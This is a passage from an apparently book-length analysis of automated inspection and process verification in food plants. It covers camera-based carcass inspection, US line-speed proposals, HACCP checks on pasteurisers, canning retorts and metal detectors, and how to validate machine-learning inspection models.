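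Tushar and Mostafa (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence in poultry processing* that a plant should judge the whole inspection chain, including the machine that acts on the result. The camera on one experimental gutting robot in their review located each carcass to within five pixels, but the robot's breakage rate was 15%.

What a person can correct depends on where she stands.

| Where she works | What she can correct | What she can't correct |
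|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | Badly positioned or obviously unfit items | Anything the machine gets wrong |
| After it, looking at passed items | Defects the machine missed | Sound items it rejected |
| On a side rail or table, looking at rejects | Sound items it rejected | Defects it missed |

### Commercial systems and laboratory results

The best evidence for automated carcass inspection comes from a spectral system that ran continuously on a commercial chicken line at 140 birds a minute. According to Tushar and Mostafa, it inspected more than 100,000 carcasses and correctly classified over 99% of the wholesome ones (its specificity) and over 96% of the unwholesome ones (its sensitivity). Its developers built the model from only 93 unwholesome carcasses, so it may do worse on diseases that were rare or absent among them.

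Suppose that one carcass in 200 is unwholesome, and that the machine correctly classifies exactly 99% of sound birds and 96% of unwholesome ones. The line carries 8,400 birds an hour, of which 42 are unwholesome. The machine flags about 40 of these and 84 sound birds. An inspector who examines only the flagged birds has 29 seconds for each, long enough to turn the carcass over and look inside, but she never sees the one or two unwholesome birds an hour that the machine passes. A second inspector looking for those on the main line would have 0.43 seconds per bird. Only one bird in nearly 5,000 would be unwholesome, and people are more likely to miss targets when they are this rare. The plant would learn more from random checks of passed birds, done off the line.

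Most other systems have had much less testing. The table gives examples from Tushar and Mostafa.

| Use | Test | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding "woody" (abnormally hard) chicken breasts by near-infrared light | 79 fillets, then three whole flocks | All 79 correct | Commercial line |
| Finding faecal contamination by fluorescence | 404 carcasses, then 114 swabs in a plant | Found contamination that people couldn't see | Pilot |
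| Locating and grading carcass defects in photographs | 7,321 images from one university plant | Good on images from that plant, untested at others | Pilot |
| Spotting defects in ready-to-eat chicken products | Images from a real production line | Often misclassified rare defects | Offline |
| Finding foreign material on chicken meat | 30 types of material | 96.5% of objects correct | Laboratory |

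Systems with high scores in the lower rows may not perform as well at another plant. Researchers often take several images of the same carcass or flock and divide them at random between training and testing. The test set then contains near-copies of the training images, which inflates the score. Lighting, bird size and line speed also vary between plants. A buyer should ask whether the test images came from flocks, days and plants not used in training. The buyer should also ask for the miss rate for each serious defect, because a good overall score can hide poor detection of a rare one.

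An inspection system may perform well on a test that measures something other than safety. Fluorescence shows where faeces may be, and some of the sites invisible to the naked eye tested positive for *Salmonella*, but a carcass that doesn't glow can still carry bacteria. Woody breast is a quality problem, so mistakes in detecting it cost money but don't make anyone ill.

*Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods* (Bittsánszky, Bilicki and colleagues, 2026) ranks slaughterhouse cameras among the most mature uses of AI in the field, but mainly for prescreening and supporting verification. It does not consider the evidence good enough for a camera to decide alone. Tushar and Mostafa similarly suggest that software handle the cases it is confident about and refer uncertain or high-risk ones to a person. This works only if the software's confidence is accurate,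 which it often isn't in unfamiliar conditions. A plant can test that accuracy by checking a sample of the confident decisions too.

Cameras can also reveal a fault in the equipment upstream. One feather left on one bird matters little, but if the share of birds with feathers left on rises sharply within an hour, the scalding tank or plucking machine probably needs attention. A person can judge that trend in minutes, without having to keep up with the line.

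### Lesions in pig carcasses

Pig slaughterhouses could use cameras to look for bitten tails, damaged ears and diseased lungs, which show how the animals lived as well as whether the meat is sound. *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* (Ferreira, Nunes and Vieira-Pinto, 2025) reports the sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of one system that examines ears and tails. The last four rows of the table are approximate values calculated from those three figures.

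| | Tail lesions | Ear lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| Specificity | 99.7% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| Pigs with a lesion, per 1,000 | 9 | 56 |
| Lesions missed, per 1,000 pigs | 2 | 13 |
| False alerts, per 1,000 pigs | 3 | 33 |
| Accuracy of a system that flags nothing | 99.1% | 94.4% |

The camera is 99.5% accurate overall when checking pigs' tails, but it misses more than a fifth of tail lesions. So few pigs have these lesions that a system that never reported one would be almost as accurate. Anyone comparing systems should therefore ignore overall accuracy and ask for sensitivity and specificity separately.

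Results for lungs depend on the size and type of the damage. Software correctly identified 99.4% of lungs free of pneumonia-like lesions in one study and 95.5% in another, but its sensitivity for lesions under two centimetres was 81.3%. For pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining around the lungs, sensitivity was 92%. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that software does better with diffuse disease than with small spots. If so, human checks would help most with small spots.

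These figures also apply only when the camera is clean and well aimed. Steam, splashes and poor lighting spoil the images, and cleaning crews can knock a camera out of alignment. Someone has to check the lighting and calibration every day, or the miss rate may rise without triggering an alarm.

### When inspectors disagree

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated against answers taken to be correct, and in most of these studies a person supplied those answers. In one study that Ferreira and colleagues review, software agreed with a human observer about tail lesions in 74% of cases. Human observers agreed with each other only slightly more often, in 80% of cases. For tails that were partly or wholly missing, which are easier to see, the software agreed with the observer in 95% of cases and observers agreed with each other in 94%.

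A simple model shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose that two inspectors each answer yes or no, are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.80

This gives a = 0.89. A perfect machine would agree with either inspector only 89% of the time, and the inspector's mistakes would count against it in the study. Similarly, software that agrees with an inspector 74% of the time would be right in about 81% of cases. It would be less accurate than the inspectors, but by about 8 percentage points rather than the 26 that separate 74% from 100%.

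High agreement can make inspection look more accurate than it is. If a developer trains software on one inspector's judgements and then tests it against the same inspector, the software can repeat her mistakes and the test will count them as correct. Two inspectors who learned from the same teacher may also make the same mistakes, so even complete agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right.

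A plant can get a better standard by having several inspectors judge each carcass separately before they discuss it, or by using other evidence, such as lung tissue examined under a microscope. Laboratory examination is too slow and expensive for every carcass but practical for a test set of a few hundred, as long as the set includes enough small and doubtful lesions.

### AI and people watching cattle

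The same difficulty affects a study of live animals. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Observation in the Assessment* (Edwards-Callaway, Loh and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people at a British slaughterhouse that kills about 500 cattle a day. The plant's cameras run around the clock, and AI checks the footage for falls, use of electric prods, repeated stunning, overcrowded pens and "questionable" handling, such as kicking an animal. Its developers trained it on footage in which people had marked such events.

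The researchers used 112 five-minute clips that the AI had already labelled. Two people with livestock experience but no auditing experience watched every clip without knowing the labels. An auditor with more than ten years' experience then reviewed the clips on which either person disagreed with the AI. The table shows the Jaccard index, which is the number of clips in which both the AI and the person recorded an event, divided by the number in which at least one did.

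| Event | Clips | First novice | Second novice | Experienced auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one stun | 27 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Electric prod | 31 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fall | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overcrowded pen | 45 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Questionable handling | 112 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first novice missed a prod that touched an animal at the start of a clip, almost out of the frame. The second didn't count one clip as a stunning failure. The AI's likely mistakes were in clips of the pens, where people recorded overcrowding in a few clips that the AI had passed. Judging whether a pen was overcrowded required a map, a capacity chart and the length of the animals' stay, so the people could have been wrong. But the experienced auditor also disagreed with the AI about some of these clips, so the AI was probably wrong about at least some of them.

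Apart from overcrowding, the AI missed nothing that the people saw, so the disagreements about questionable handling must have been over events that the AI flagged and the people didn't. Since the experienced auditor accepted most of the AI's labels, the novices probably overlooked some real events, although the AI may also have raised a false alarm. There were very few clips of this kind, so the 0.50 and 0.80 could easily have been different.

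The study's main weakness is that the researchers used the AI's own labels both to choose the clips and as the answer key. An event the AI missed could appear only by luck, in a clip it had labelled compliant. Suppose one camera's AI misses one fall in every 15-hour shift, which contains 180 five-minute periods. If the researchers drew 40 compliant clips at random from that camera, there would be an 80% chance that none showed a missed fall. The study supports the claim that people mostly agree with the AI's alerts, but it is weak evidence that the AI catches nearly everything.

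The AI and the people could also agree about a stun and both be wrong, because they counted shots and recorded a failure if there was more than one. A slaughterman may fire a second shot as a precaution at an animal that is already unconscious, and a single shot can fail without anyone repeating it. Someone has to look at the animal's eyes and breathing to find out whether it is unconscious.

The plant uses the AI to flag possible problems, and a person then watches the footage and decides whether an incident needs follow-up. That makes sense for questionable handling, where context matters. The plant should also have someone watch a random sample of the footage that the AI passed, especially footage of the pens.

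### Plant staff and federal inspectors in the US

US law requires federal inspection of every slaughtered chicken. Inspectors from the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) used to do most of the sorting. Under the New Poultry Inspection System, optional for chicken and turkey plants since 2014, plant employees first remove unfit carcasses and trim defects. A federal inspector at the end of the line then looks at every remaining bird. Pig plants have had a similar option since 2019.

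In February 2026 FSIS proposed faster lines for plants that use the newer inspection systems. *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) would raise the limit for chickens from 140 to 175 birds a minute and for turkeys from 55 to 60. *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) would remove the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour and let each plant set its own speed if it keeps contamination under control. The table shows the time per carcass at these speeds.

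| Line | Speed | Seconds per carcass |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens, older system with four inspectors | 35 a minute for each inspector | 1.71 |
| Chickens, newer system, existing limit | 140 a minute | 0.43 |
| Chickens, proposed limit | 175 a minute | 0.34 |
| Turkeys, existing limit | 55 a minute | 1.09 |
| Turkeys, proposed limit | 60 a minute | 1.00 |
| Pigs, existing limit | 1,106 an hour | 3.25 |
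| Pigs, fastest speed in a recent trial | 1,450 an hour | 2.48 |

The proposal would cut the inspection time per chicken by a fifth. The earlier change from four inspectors to one had already cut it by three-quarters. People move their eyes about three times a second, so at 175 birds a minute the inspector gets roughly one look at each.

Both proposals change how fast the line may run. Neither introduces AI, and a federal inspector still looks at every carcass. The May 2026 rule on visual inspection of pigs doesn't introduce AI either. Visual inspection means looking at a carcass without feeling or cutting it, which spreads fewer bacteria between carcasses. But an inspector who only looks has the same kind of evidence as a camera, so if a plant also installs cameras, the inspector and the cameras are more likely to miss the same lesions.

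The line-speed rules were still proposals on 5 May, two weeks after the comment period closed, according to Food Engineering's *USDA Considers Proposals to Update Line Speed Rules* (2026). A plant manager should check for a final rule before relying on the new limits. Some plants already run faster under waivers, and chicken plants with waivers produced a third of US young chicken in 2024.

### Would faster lines weaken inspection?

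FSIS argues that a federal inspector can work faster under the newer system because employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed the birds, so more of them will pass. Sorting does reduce the work each bird requires, but it also makes unfit birds rarer. Suppose 1% of birds are unfit and employees remove 90% of those. At 175 birds a minute, the inspector has to find about ten unfit birds an hour among 10,400, and the research on rare targets suggests that she will miss a larger share of them than if the birds were unsorted.

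FSIS relies mainly on a study it commissioned of 97 chicken plants in 2018 and 2019 for evidence on food safety. Plants with waivers to exceed 140 birds a minute had no significant increase in *Salmonella* or in recorded violations of food safety rules. The agency says its continuing checks of the plants' own test results support the same conclusion.

This evidence has several weaknesses. A plant could get a waiver only if it already met the *Salmonella* standard and had a good compliance record, so the study compared faster lines at selected plants with slower lines at a wider range of plants. Several plants with waivers also ran at only 140 to 160 birds a minute. Violations are recorded only when inspectors notice them, so if inspectors missed more at higher speeds, recorded violations could fall even if the condition of the carcasses worsened.

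*Salmonella* test results don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, because a laboratory detects the bacteria. They are good evidence that faster lines didn't greatly increase this hazard at those plants. But nobody can see *Salmonella* on a carcass, so the tests don't measure whether inspectors still catch diseased birds. FSIS could measure that by asking experienced inspectors to re-examine large random samples of the birds passed at each speed.

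Inspectors already take ten birds at a time off the line for closer checks. These checks are useful for detecting widespread contamination, but if one carcass in 200 has a defect, a ten-bird sample would include a defective carcass only about 5% of the time.

A USDA spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that inspectors can still slow or stop a line if food safety or process control fails (*Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern*, 2026), and the proposals state this power explicitly. It gives inspectors authority, one of the conditions for effective oversight described earlier, but they can use it only after they notice that something is wrong, and it doesn't give them time to do that.

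The industry's case for faster lines is mostly economic. The National Chicken Council, which represents producers, says they would make chicken cheaper, create jobs and match speeds common abroad, without compromising food or worker safety. The Meat Institute, which represents meat packers, says in The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* that settled rules would let companies invest. FSIS's middle estimates of the net benefit are $184 million a year for poultry and $253 million a year for pigs.

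Food & Water Watch, a consumer and environmental group, replies that these plants are breeding grounds for disease and antibiotic resistance and need more oversight. The statement quoted in The New Lede gives no figures on line speed. Compassion in World Farming, an animal welfare group, objects that nobody can humanely stun an animal in a third of a second. Machines stun chickens, often several at once, so each bird may spend more than a third of a second in the stunner. The objection is stronger when applied to oversight, because workers on faster lines would have less time to notice a bird the machine had failed to stun.

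### Two readings of the worker-safety studies

Unions have focused on injuries to plant workers, which also matter for inspection because the same workers do the first sorting. In 2021, after the United Food and Commercial Workers union sued, a federal court restored the speed limit on pig slaughter lines. It ruled that the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) had invited comments on worker safety and then ignored them. FSIS let six pig plants run faster in a trial and commissioned studies of pork and poultry workers, which it published in January 2025.

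FSIS and the union now cite the same poultry study. FSIS says the study found no association between faster gutting lines and the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as carpal tunnel syndrome. The union says it found that 81% of the workers evaluated were at high risk, and that risk was higher for those who handled more birds per minute. The scientists who led the research side with the union on policy, writing in comments quoted in The New Republic's *New Trump Rules Will Make Meat Processing a Lot Deadlier* that their results "do not support the Proposed Rule".

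Both descriptions of the findings can be true. When a plant runs its line 25% faster, each worker handles as many birds as before if the plant adds 25% more workers, but 25% more birds if it adds none. Line speed therefore matters less than the number of birds per worker. FSIS says it has no authority over plant workers' safety, and it proposes to drop the yearly statement in which plants confirm they monitor working conditions. The scientists' objection is reasonable, because the study does not show that faster lines are safe for workers at plants that don't hire more people.

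A poultry plant that speeds up its line without adding sorters gives each sorter less time per bird and sends more unfit carcasses to the federal inspector, who also has less time per bird. Plants that already run faster told FSIS that they consider how many trained sorters are available when they choose a speed. A manager could make this a written rule that sets a maximum speed for each number of sorters on duty.

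### Inspecting cattle by video

Distance can be a bigger obstacle than speed. When a cow breaks a leg or dislocates a hip, EU rules let the farmer have her slaughtered on the farm and sell the meat, but only if an official veterinarian inspects her there first. In Denmark, the cost of the visit gives farmers a reason to send the carcass for rendering into non-food products instead.

In *Pilot study of online ante-mortem inspection for emergency slaughtered cattle in Denmark*, Poulsen, Alban and Dresling (2025), who work for an industry body, the Danish Agriculture and Food Council, tested whether a video call could replace a vet's visit to the farm. The farmer filmed the animal while a vet told him what to show. No software judged the animal. The vet decided whether the picture was good enough and whether the animal was fit for slaughter, then drove to the farm and examined it in person.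 A second vet later judged the recording without knowing the first vet's conclusions.

The physical examination changed the decision for four of the 38 animals. Three that the vet would have sent for rendering were fit for slaughter, and one that seemed fit on video was not. The second vet had also approved that animal from the recording, so asking for a second opinion on the same video wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

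The vets agreed on whether the video was good enough in 34 of the 38 cases. But the first vet accepted 95% of the videos and the second 89%, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. They also agreed on whether the animal was fit for slaughter in 34 cases, with a kappa of 0.54.

Poulsen and colleagues excluded 12 of their 55 recordings because of missing sound, blurred pictures or other technical problems. On a working farm, each of these failures would have required a vet to visit. The farmer also controls what the vet sees and loses money if the vet refuses the animal. In most cases, farm staff took the cow's temperature before the call and reported it to the vet. The researchers sensibly recommend taking the temperature on camera, asking about recent medicines and saving the video.

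EU law didn't allow video inspection for these animals at the time of the study, so a farmer or vet who wants to use it should check the current rules. If it becomes legal, the vet should keep the right to visit whenever she is in doubt, and should visit some of the animals she has approved on video to check for any she wrongly passed.

### Choosing which seafood to examine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees far more import shipments than its staff can examine. Its screening system, PREDICT, scores each shipment's risk using information such as the product, its origin and the companies' records. In 2019, the FDA tested machine learning on past seafood shipments. It said the method could almost triple the likelihood of identifying a shipment of public health concern, and later tried it at ports.

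The software determines which shipments FDA staff review. The staff decide whether to open a shipment or take samples, laboratories test the samples, and officials decide whether to refuse entry. But the system can clear a low-risk shipment automatically, without a separate decision by anyone at the FDA.

Tripling the success rate of inspections can still leave most contaminated shipments undetected. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 shipments are contaminated and that staff can examine 200. If they chose at random, they would examine about four contaminated shipments. If they tripled that rate, they would examine about 12, and the other 188 would enter the country unexamined.

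As with carcasses that a machine has passed, staff need to examine some shipments with low risk scores at random. Otherwise a supplier with a good record could start shipping contaminated shrimp without its score changing.

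## Verifying automated process controls in food plants

An inspector can re-examine a carcass that a camera passed, but nobody can tell by looking at a carton of milk whether the milk got hot enough, so the plant has to check the process instead. Most food plants do this with hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a system that Pillsbury developed with NASA and the US Army in the 1960s to make safe food for astronauts.

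### How HACCP divides the work

The main international text is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) from Codex Alimentarius, a joint food-standards body of two UN agencies. A plant first lists its hazards, such as metal from a broken chopping blade, and decides which steps are critical control points. It then makes a plan for each one.

| Element | Meaning | For a milk pasteuriser |
|---|---|---|
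| Critical limit | A measurable or observable line between acceptable and unacceptable food | 72 °C for 15 seconds |
| Monitoring | Planned measurements that show whether the step is within its limit | A sensor records the temperature continuously |
| Corrective action | Regaining control, dealing with the affected food and preventing a repeat | Reheat the milk and repair the heater |
| Verification | Further checks that the control is working as intended | Compare the sensor with another thermometer |
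| Validation | Evidence that the control can deal with the hazard | Studies of how heat kills bacteria in milk |
| Records | Proof of all of these | Temperature charts and thermometer tests |

A sensor can do the monitoring, and Codex Alimentarius recommends continuous monitoring where possible. But a sensor's own readings can't reveal its error, so someone has to verify them against other evidence. Codex recommends that this be someone other than the person who does the monitoring and takes corrective action. An operator who has watched a normal chart all day has little reason to doubt it, and may not want to find that she missed a fault.

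Validation covers mistakes in the limit itself. If the limit for milk were set at 65 °C for 15 seconds, a plant with accurate instruments could meet it every day and still sell dangerous milk.

Codex also recommends adjusting the process when readings drift towards a limit. If a pasteuriser falls from 74 °C to 72.5 °C during a morning, no milk is underheated yet, but the operator should find out why. Software can flag such trends, and a false alarm here wastes only a few minutes.

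In the US, government inspectors provide an additional check on meat and poultry plants. FSIS (2021) instructs its inspectors to verify the plant's own monitoring, verification, corrective actions and records.

### A pasteuriser that diverts underheated milk

US states base their rules for milk plants on a model code, FDA's *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023). The Alabama Administrative Code describes how a continuous pasteuriser works under these rules.

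1. A timing pump limits how fast the milk can flow.
2. After heating, the milk spends at least 15 seconds in a holding tube.
3. At the end of the tube, it passes an indicating thermometer, which a person reads, and the sensor of a recorder that also controls a valve.
4. If this second sensor reads 72 °C or more, the valve sends the milk forward. Otherwise the milk goes back to the supply tank.

The valve acts without anyone's approval, which is sensible because a person would react too slowly and a needless diversion only means heating some milk twice. But the valve and the chart depend on the same sensor. If the sensor reads one degree too high, the valve will let through milk at 71 °C while the chart shows 72 °C. Someone could detect the error by comparing the chart with the indicating thermometer.

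| What a person checks | Against what | How often | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Indicating thermometer | Daily | The recorder reads too high |
| Temperatures at which the valve switches | Indicating thermometer | Daily | The valve opens too early or closes too late |
| Indicating thermometer | Certified test thermometer | Every three months | The plant's own reference has drifted |
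| Holding time | A timed salt test | Every six months | The milk flows too fast |
| Finished milk | An enzyme test | On the plant's sampling schedule | Raw milk has got through |

A 2001 edition of the ordinance, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, required the indicating thermometer to be adjusted if its reading differed from the test thermometer's by more than 0.25 °C. The ordinance changes regularly, so plants should follow the edition their state has adopted. The Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 PMO Changes* lists the latest amendments.

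The salt test is needed because a temperature chart does not record holding time. Suppose milk flows at 10,000 litres an hour, or 2.78 litres a second, through a tube that holds 50 litres. The milk takes 18 seconds on average to pass through, but the fastest milk, in the middle of the tube, takes only 15 if it moves 20% faster than average. If someone then speeds up the pump by 10%, the fastest milk takes 13.6 seconds, and the chart can still show a steady 72 °C. To find this fault, a tester runs water through the pasteuriser instead of milk, injects salt solution at one end of the tube and times how long conductivity takes to rise at the other. The tester then calculates the holding time for milk from the result. Inspectors also seal the pump's speed setting so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

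The daily comparison limits harm more than the quarterly one. If a bad sensor went unnoticed until the quarterly test, people would already have drunk most of the affected milk. Even a daily comparison can leave 160,000 litres in doubt on a 16-hour run, so a cautious plant compares the instruments again at the end of the run, before it releases the milk.

### Two thermometers on a canning retort

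Low-acid canned foods such as beans, soup and meat need more heat than milk, because the spores of the bacterium that causes botulism survive boiling. Canners heat the sealed cans with pressurized steam in a vessel called a retort. An automatic controller holds the temperature, and a recorder charts it.

The FDA's canning rule, published in the US government's online regulations (eCFR, *Equipment and procedures*), also requires an indicating thermometer as the reference for the processing temperature. The thermometer must be accurate to 1 °F and tested at least once a year against an instrument traceable to a national standard. The rule allows one device to be both recorder and controller, which creates the same problem as the pasteuriser's shared sensor.

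The recorder must agree with the thermometer as closely as possible and may never read higher. This is because the two directions of error have different consequences. A recorder that reads too low makes the plant overcook some soup, while one that reads too high can hide undercooking. Canners compare temperatures using the formula

L = 10^((T − 250) / 18)

where T is the temperature of the food in °F and L is how fast spores die compared with 250 °F (121 °C). At 248 °F, L is 0.77. If the chart shows 250 °F but the food reaches only 248 °F, each minute at that temperature therefore kills spores as well as only 46 seconds at 250 °F. For the same reason, FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 15* advises a conservative reading when the recorder has drawn a thick line.

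A matching thermometer and chart still leave some faults undiscovered, so the operator also has other checks to make on each batch.

1. Before heating, measure the temperature of the food in the cans. Colder food takes longer to heat.
2. Let steam drive the air out of the retort, and start timing only when this is finished and the thermometer has reached the set temperature. Trapped air can keep some cans cooler than the steam around the thermometer.
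3. During heating, compare the thermometer with the recorder and watch that steam is escaping from the small vents called bleeders.
4. Afterwards, look at the heat-sensitive marker on every basket. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), this check is meant to catch baskets that skipped the retort altogether.

The marker is cheap and deals with a mistake that no thermometer could detect. Even if a retort heats every batch correctly, a worker can wheel an unheated basket past it to the labelling machine.

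FDA has allowed digital instruments in place of mercury thermometers since 2011. Digital instruments are easier to read, but a buyer should check that the instrument has its own sensor, because two displays of the same signal will agree even when the signal is wrong.

### Reviewing the records in time

Someone also has to read the records, and the deadline for this varies widely.

| Food | Deadline for reviewing monitoring records |
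|---|---|
| Most foods under FDA's preventive controls rule | 7 working days, or longer with a written justification |
| Juice | 7 days |
| Canned poultry, in the 2007 rules | 1 working day |

The first deadline comes from FDA's rule in the eCFR, the second from the juice rule, also in the eCFR, and the third from FSIS (2007). FDA's canning rule also sets a deadline of one working day and requires the review to be done before the food ships.

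A records review that takes seven working days is too slow to protect people who eat fresh food. A line that makes 120 packs a minute for 16 hours a day would make about 800,000 packs in that time, and many would reach kitchens before anyone noticed a bad reading. The review would still show that the plant needed a recall. Codex describes reviewing records before releasing the product, which is a better rule for any critical control point. Software can help by comparing every reading with the limit within seconds, leaving the reviewer to examine gaps and anything unusual.

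Reviewers can usefully compare the chart with the operator's handwritten readings. The meat and poultry canning rule in the eCFR requires the recorder's clock to be within 15 minutes of the times on the written records, so that a reviewer can match them. Thermometer readings that stay identical for weeks are worth questioning, because real readings vary a little.

The FDA's preventive controls rule lets a plant keep only "exception records" for refrigerated storage, which show when it lost control of the temperature. This reduces paperwork, but the absence of exception records may mean either that the cold store stayed cold or that the logger stopped working. A plant that relies on exception records should therefore have the logger send a regular signal that it is running, and periodically warm the sensor to check that the logger records an exception.

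### Metal detectors, X-ray machines and test pieces

A metal detector surrounds the conveyor with a magnetic field, and any metal passing through disturbs the field. An X-ray machine detects material denser than the food, so it can also find glass, stone and some bone. When either machine detects a contaminant, it triggers an arm or air jet that removes the pack.

Staff check metal detectors with test pieces, usually small balls of iron, stainless steel or another material fixed in a card or plastic stick. Food Safety Magazine's *Building a Rigorous Calibration Program* lists metal detectors among the instruments that plants need to calibrate, but a yearly calibration isn't enough. The magazine compares the two kinds of check to those on a scale, which an outside body may calibrate once or twice a year while the plant's own staff test it routinely with standard weights.

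To test a metal detector properly, the operator puts the test piece in a real pack of food, because wet or salty food affects the signal. The piece should pass through the part of the opening where the detector is least sensitive, usually the centre. The operator then checks that the pack has landed in the reject bin. The machine fails the test if it sounds an alarm but pushes the wrong pack off the belt.

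On a line making 120 packs a minute, suppose that the test at ten o'clock succeeds and the one at eleven fails. The machine may have stopped working at any time in between, so the plant has to hold

120 × 60 = 7,200 packs

and put them through a working machine. On average only half of them will have passed after the fault began, but nobody knows which half. If the plant had tested every 15 minutes, it would have held 1,800.

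More frequent tests take more labour. Suppose a test costs $4 in staff time and lost production, the line runs for 16 hours a day, one test fails every 40 days, and rechecking costs 5 cents a pack.

| Time between tests | Packs in doubt after a failure | Daily cost of tests | Average daily cost of rechecking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | $256 | $2 | $258 |
| 30 minutes | 3,600 | $128 | $5 | $133 |
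| 1 hour | 7,200 | $64 | $9 | $73 |
| 2 hours | 14,400 | $32 | $18 | $50 |
| 4 hours | 28,800 | $16 | $36 | $52 |
| 8 hours | 57,600 | $8 | $72 | $80 |

The cheapest interval between checks is about 2 hours 40 minutes. The calculation is like the one for checking a milking robot, except that the plant pays for the whole interval instead of half, because it can't tell when the fault began.

These totals assume the packs are still in the building. If lorries collect them two hours after packing and the plant tests every four hours, 14,400 packs would already be gone when a test failed. Recalling them at $2 a pack would add $720 a day on average, far more than the labour saved. The plant should keep each pack until the machine has passed its next test, so it also has to test at the end of the last shift. If it can't store that many packs, it has to test more often.

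The canning rule lets a plant keep the same pack code for up to five hours, which on this line would cover 36,000 cans. A plant that tests hourly but can't tell one hour's cans from another's may have to recall all of them.

A passed test is stronger evidence that a detector works at all than that it works well. A detector whose performance has declined so that it finds only 90% of test pieces will still find three in a row 73% of the time. Over a day with 16 tests of three pieces each, the chance of finding all 48 is below 1%, so the decline will show up in the log if staff record every miss, but not if they repeat a failed test until the detector passes and record only the last result. A test ball also can't represent every fragment, because a thin wire can pass through a metal detector unnoticed at one angle and set it off at another.

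### Two outbreaks from heat-treated food

In 1985, pasteurised milk from one dairy plant caused more than 16,000 laboratory-confirmed *Salmonella* infections in Illinois. An estimated 170,000 to 200,000 people were affected, based on surveys. The same strain had caused smaller clusters of illness in the previous ten months, and investigators suspected that it had survived in the plant and repeatedly contaminated milk after pasteurisation.

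If bacteria entered the milk after the valve, a correct temperature chart would not have shown it, because the chart covers the milk only up to that point. Testing samples of finished milk and swabs from equipment farther along the line could have caught the problem. An enzyme test alone might have missed it, since that test detects raw milk, not bacteria living in a pipe. Anyone who relies on a pasteuriser's record should also trace the pipes from the valve to the carton and check what could get in.

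In 2007, canned chili sauce caused eight cases of botulism in Indiana, Ohio and Texas, and the cannery recalled 39 million cans. Inspectors found violations of the federal canning rules that could have let spores survive the heating. A plant that keeps records can still ship underheated cans in two ways. The reviewer may miss a problem that the records show, or the records may look normal because the plant's checks failed to reveal a fault in its instruments or equipment. Reading the records more carefully helps only in the first case. In the second, the plant needs evidence from outside the records, such as a reading from a reference thermometer or a study of how evenly the retort heats.

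### Learned models without a fixed limit

HACCP works well for heat because anyone with a good thermometer can check the limit without understanding the controller's software. A machine-learning model can't be checked this way. If it rejects packs with contamination scores above 0.50, a threshold that someone chose, and gives a pack a score of 0.31, no instrument can confirm that the pack is safe.

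Recent official guidance doesn't settle what a plant should do about this. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety* (van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi, 2025), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, identifies uses for AI in scientific advice, inspection and border control, and the operations of food safety authorities, according to UN Innovation Network's *Artificial intelligence for food safety*. Food Safety Magazine lists better governance, training and data among the report's recommendations to those authorities. In Britain, the FSA Science Council, which advises the Food Standards Agency, sees fundamental questions about accountability, explainability and trust. These concerns are reasonable, but a plant manager still has to decide what critical limit to enter.

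A plant should keep any existing physical limit and let the model work within it. For example, a model could choose the cooking time for each tray of chicken from its weight and starting temperature. The critical limit would still be a validated core temperature, which staff would check with a separate probe. The model could lengthen the cooking time, but a fixed control would prevent it from releasing a tray below the limit.

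This is safer than relying on the model's test results, however good they are. Standard pasteurisation cuts the number of the most heat-resistant bacteria it targets at least 100,000-fold. If a model finds the contamination in all 300 contaminated test packs, we can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1% of packs like those. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100,000, the plant would need to test 300,000 contaminated packs without a miss.

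Some hazards have no such limit. Heating can't remove bone fragments from a fish fillet, for example, and a model that reads X-ray images may be the best way to find them. HACCP needs some adaptation in such cases.

| Element | Steam retort | Model that looks for bone in X-ray images |
|---|---|---|
| Critical limit | Validated time and temperature | Every pack goes through a machine that passed its tests before and afterwards |
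| Monitoring | Temperature record | Record of image quality, belt speed and share of packs rejected |
| Corrective action | Hold the batch, then reheat or destroy it | Hold packs back to the last passed test and inspect them another way |
| Verification | Reference thermometer | Real bone fragments in real packs; random passed packs opened by hand |
| Validation | Heat studies | Tests on packs from suppliers and days not used in training |

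Real fragments are better than standard test balls here, because a model could learn to recognise a metal ball on a card and still miss a curved sliver of bone.

Software updates need the most attention. Under FDA's preventive controls rule, a plant must revalidate a control whenever a change could affect whether it works, and a person with recognised training or equivalent experience must do or oversee the revalidation. Although the 2015 rule wasn't written with learned models in mind, a new version of the model is such a change. The plant should therefore refuse automatic updates and should not let the model keep learning from the production line while it controls safety. A new fish supplier or a different tray may also require new tests, even if the software stays the same.

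The plant also needs to record which software version checked each pack. Suppose the supplier installs a faulty update on Monday evening and the plant discovers the fault on Thursday evening. If the plant runs 16 hours a day at 120 packs a minute, it will have checked 345,600 packs with the faulty version. Without a record of the version, it couldn't tell which packs were affected.

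## Designing displays and alarms that keep people checking

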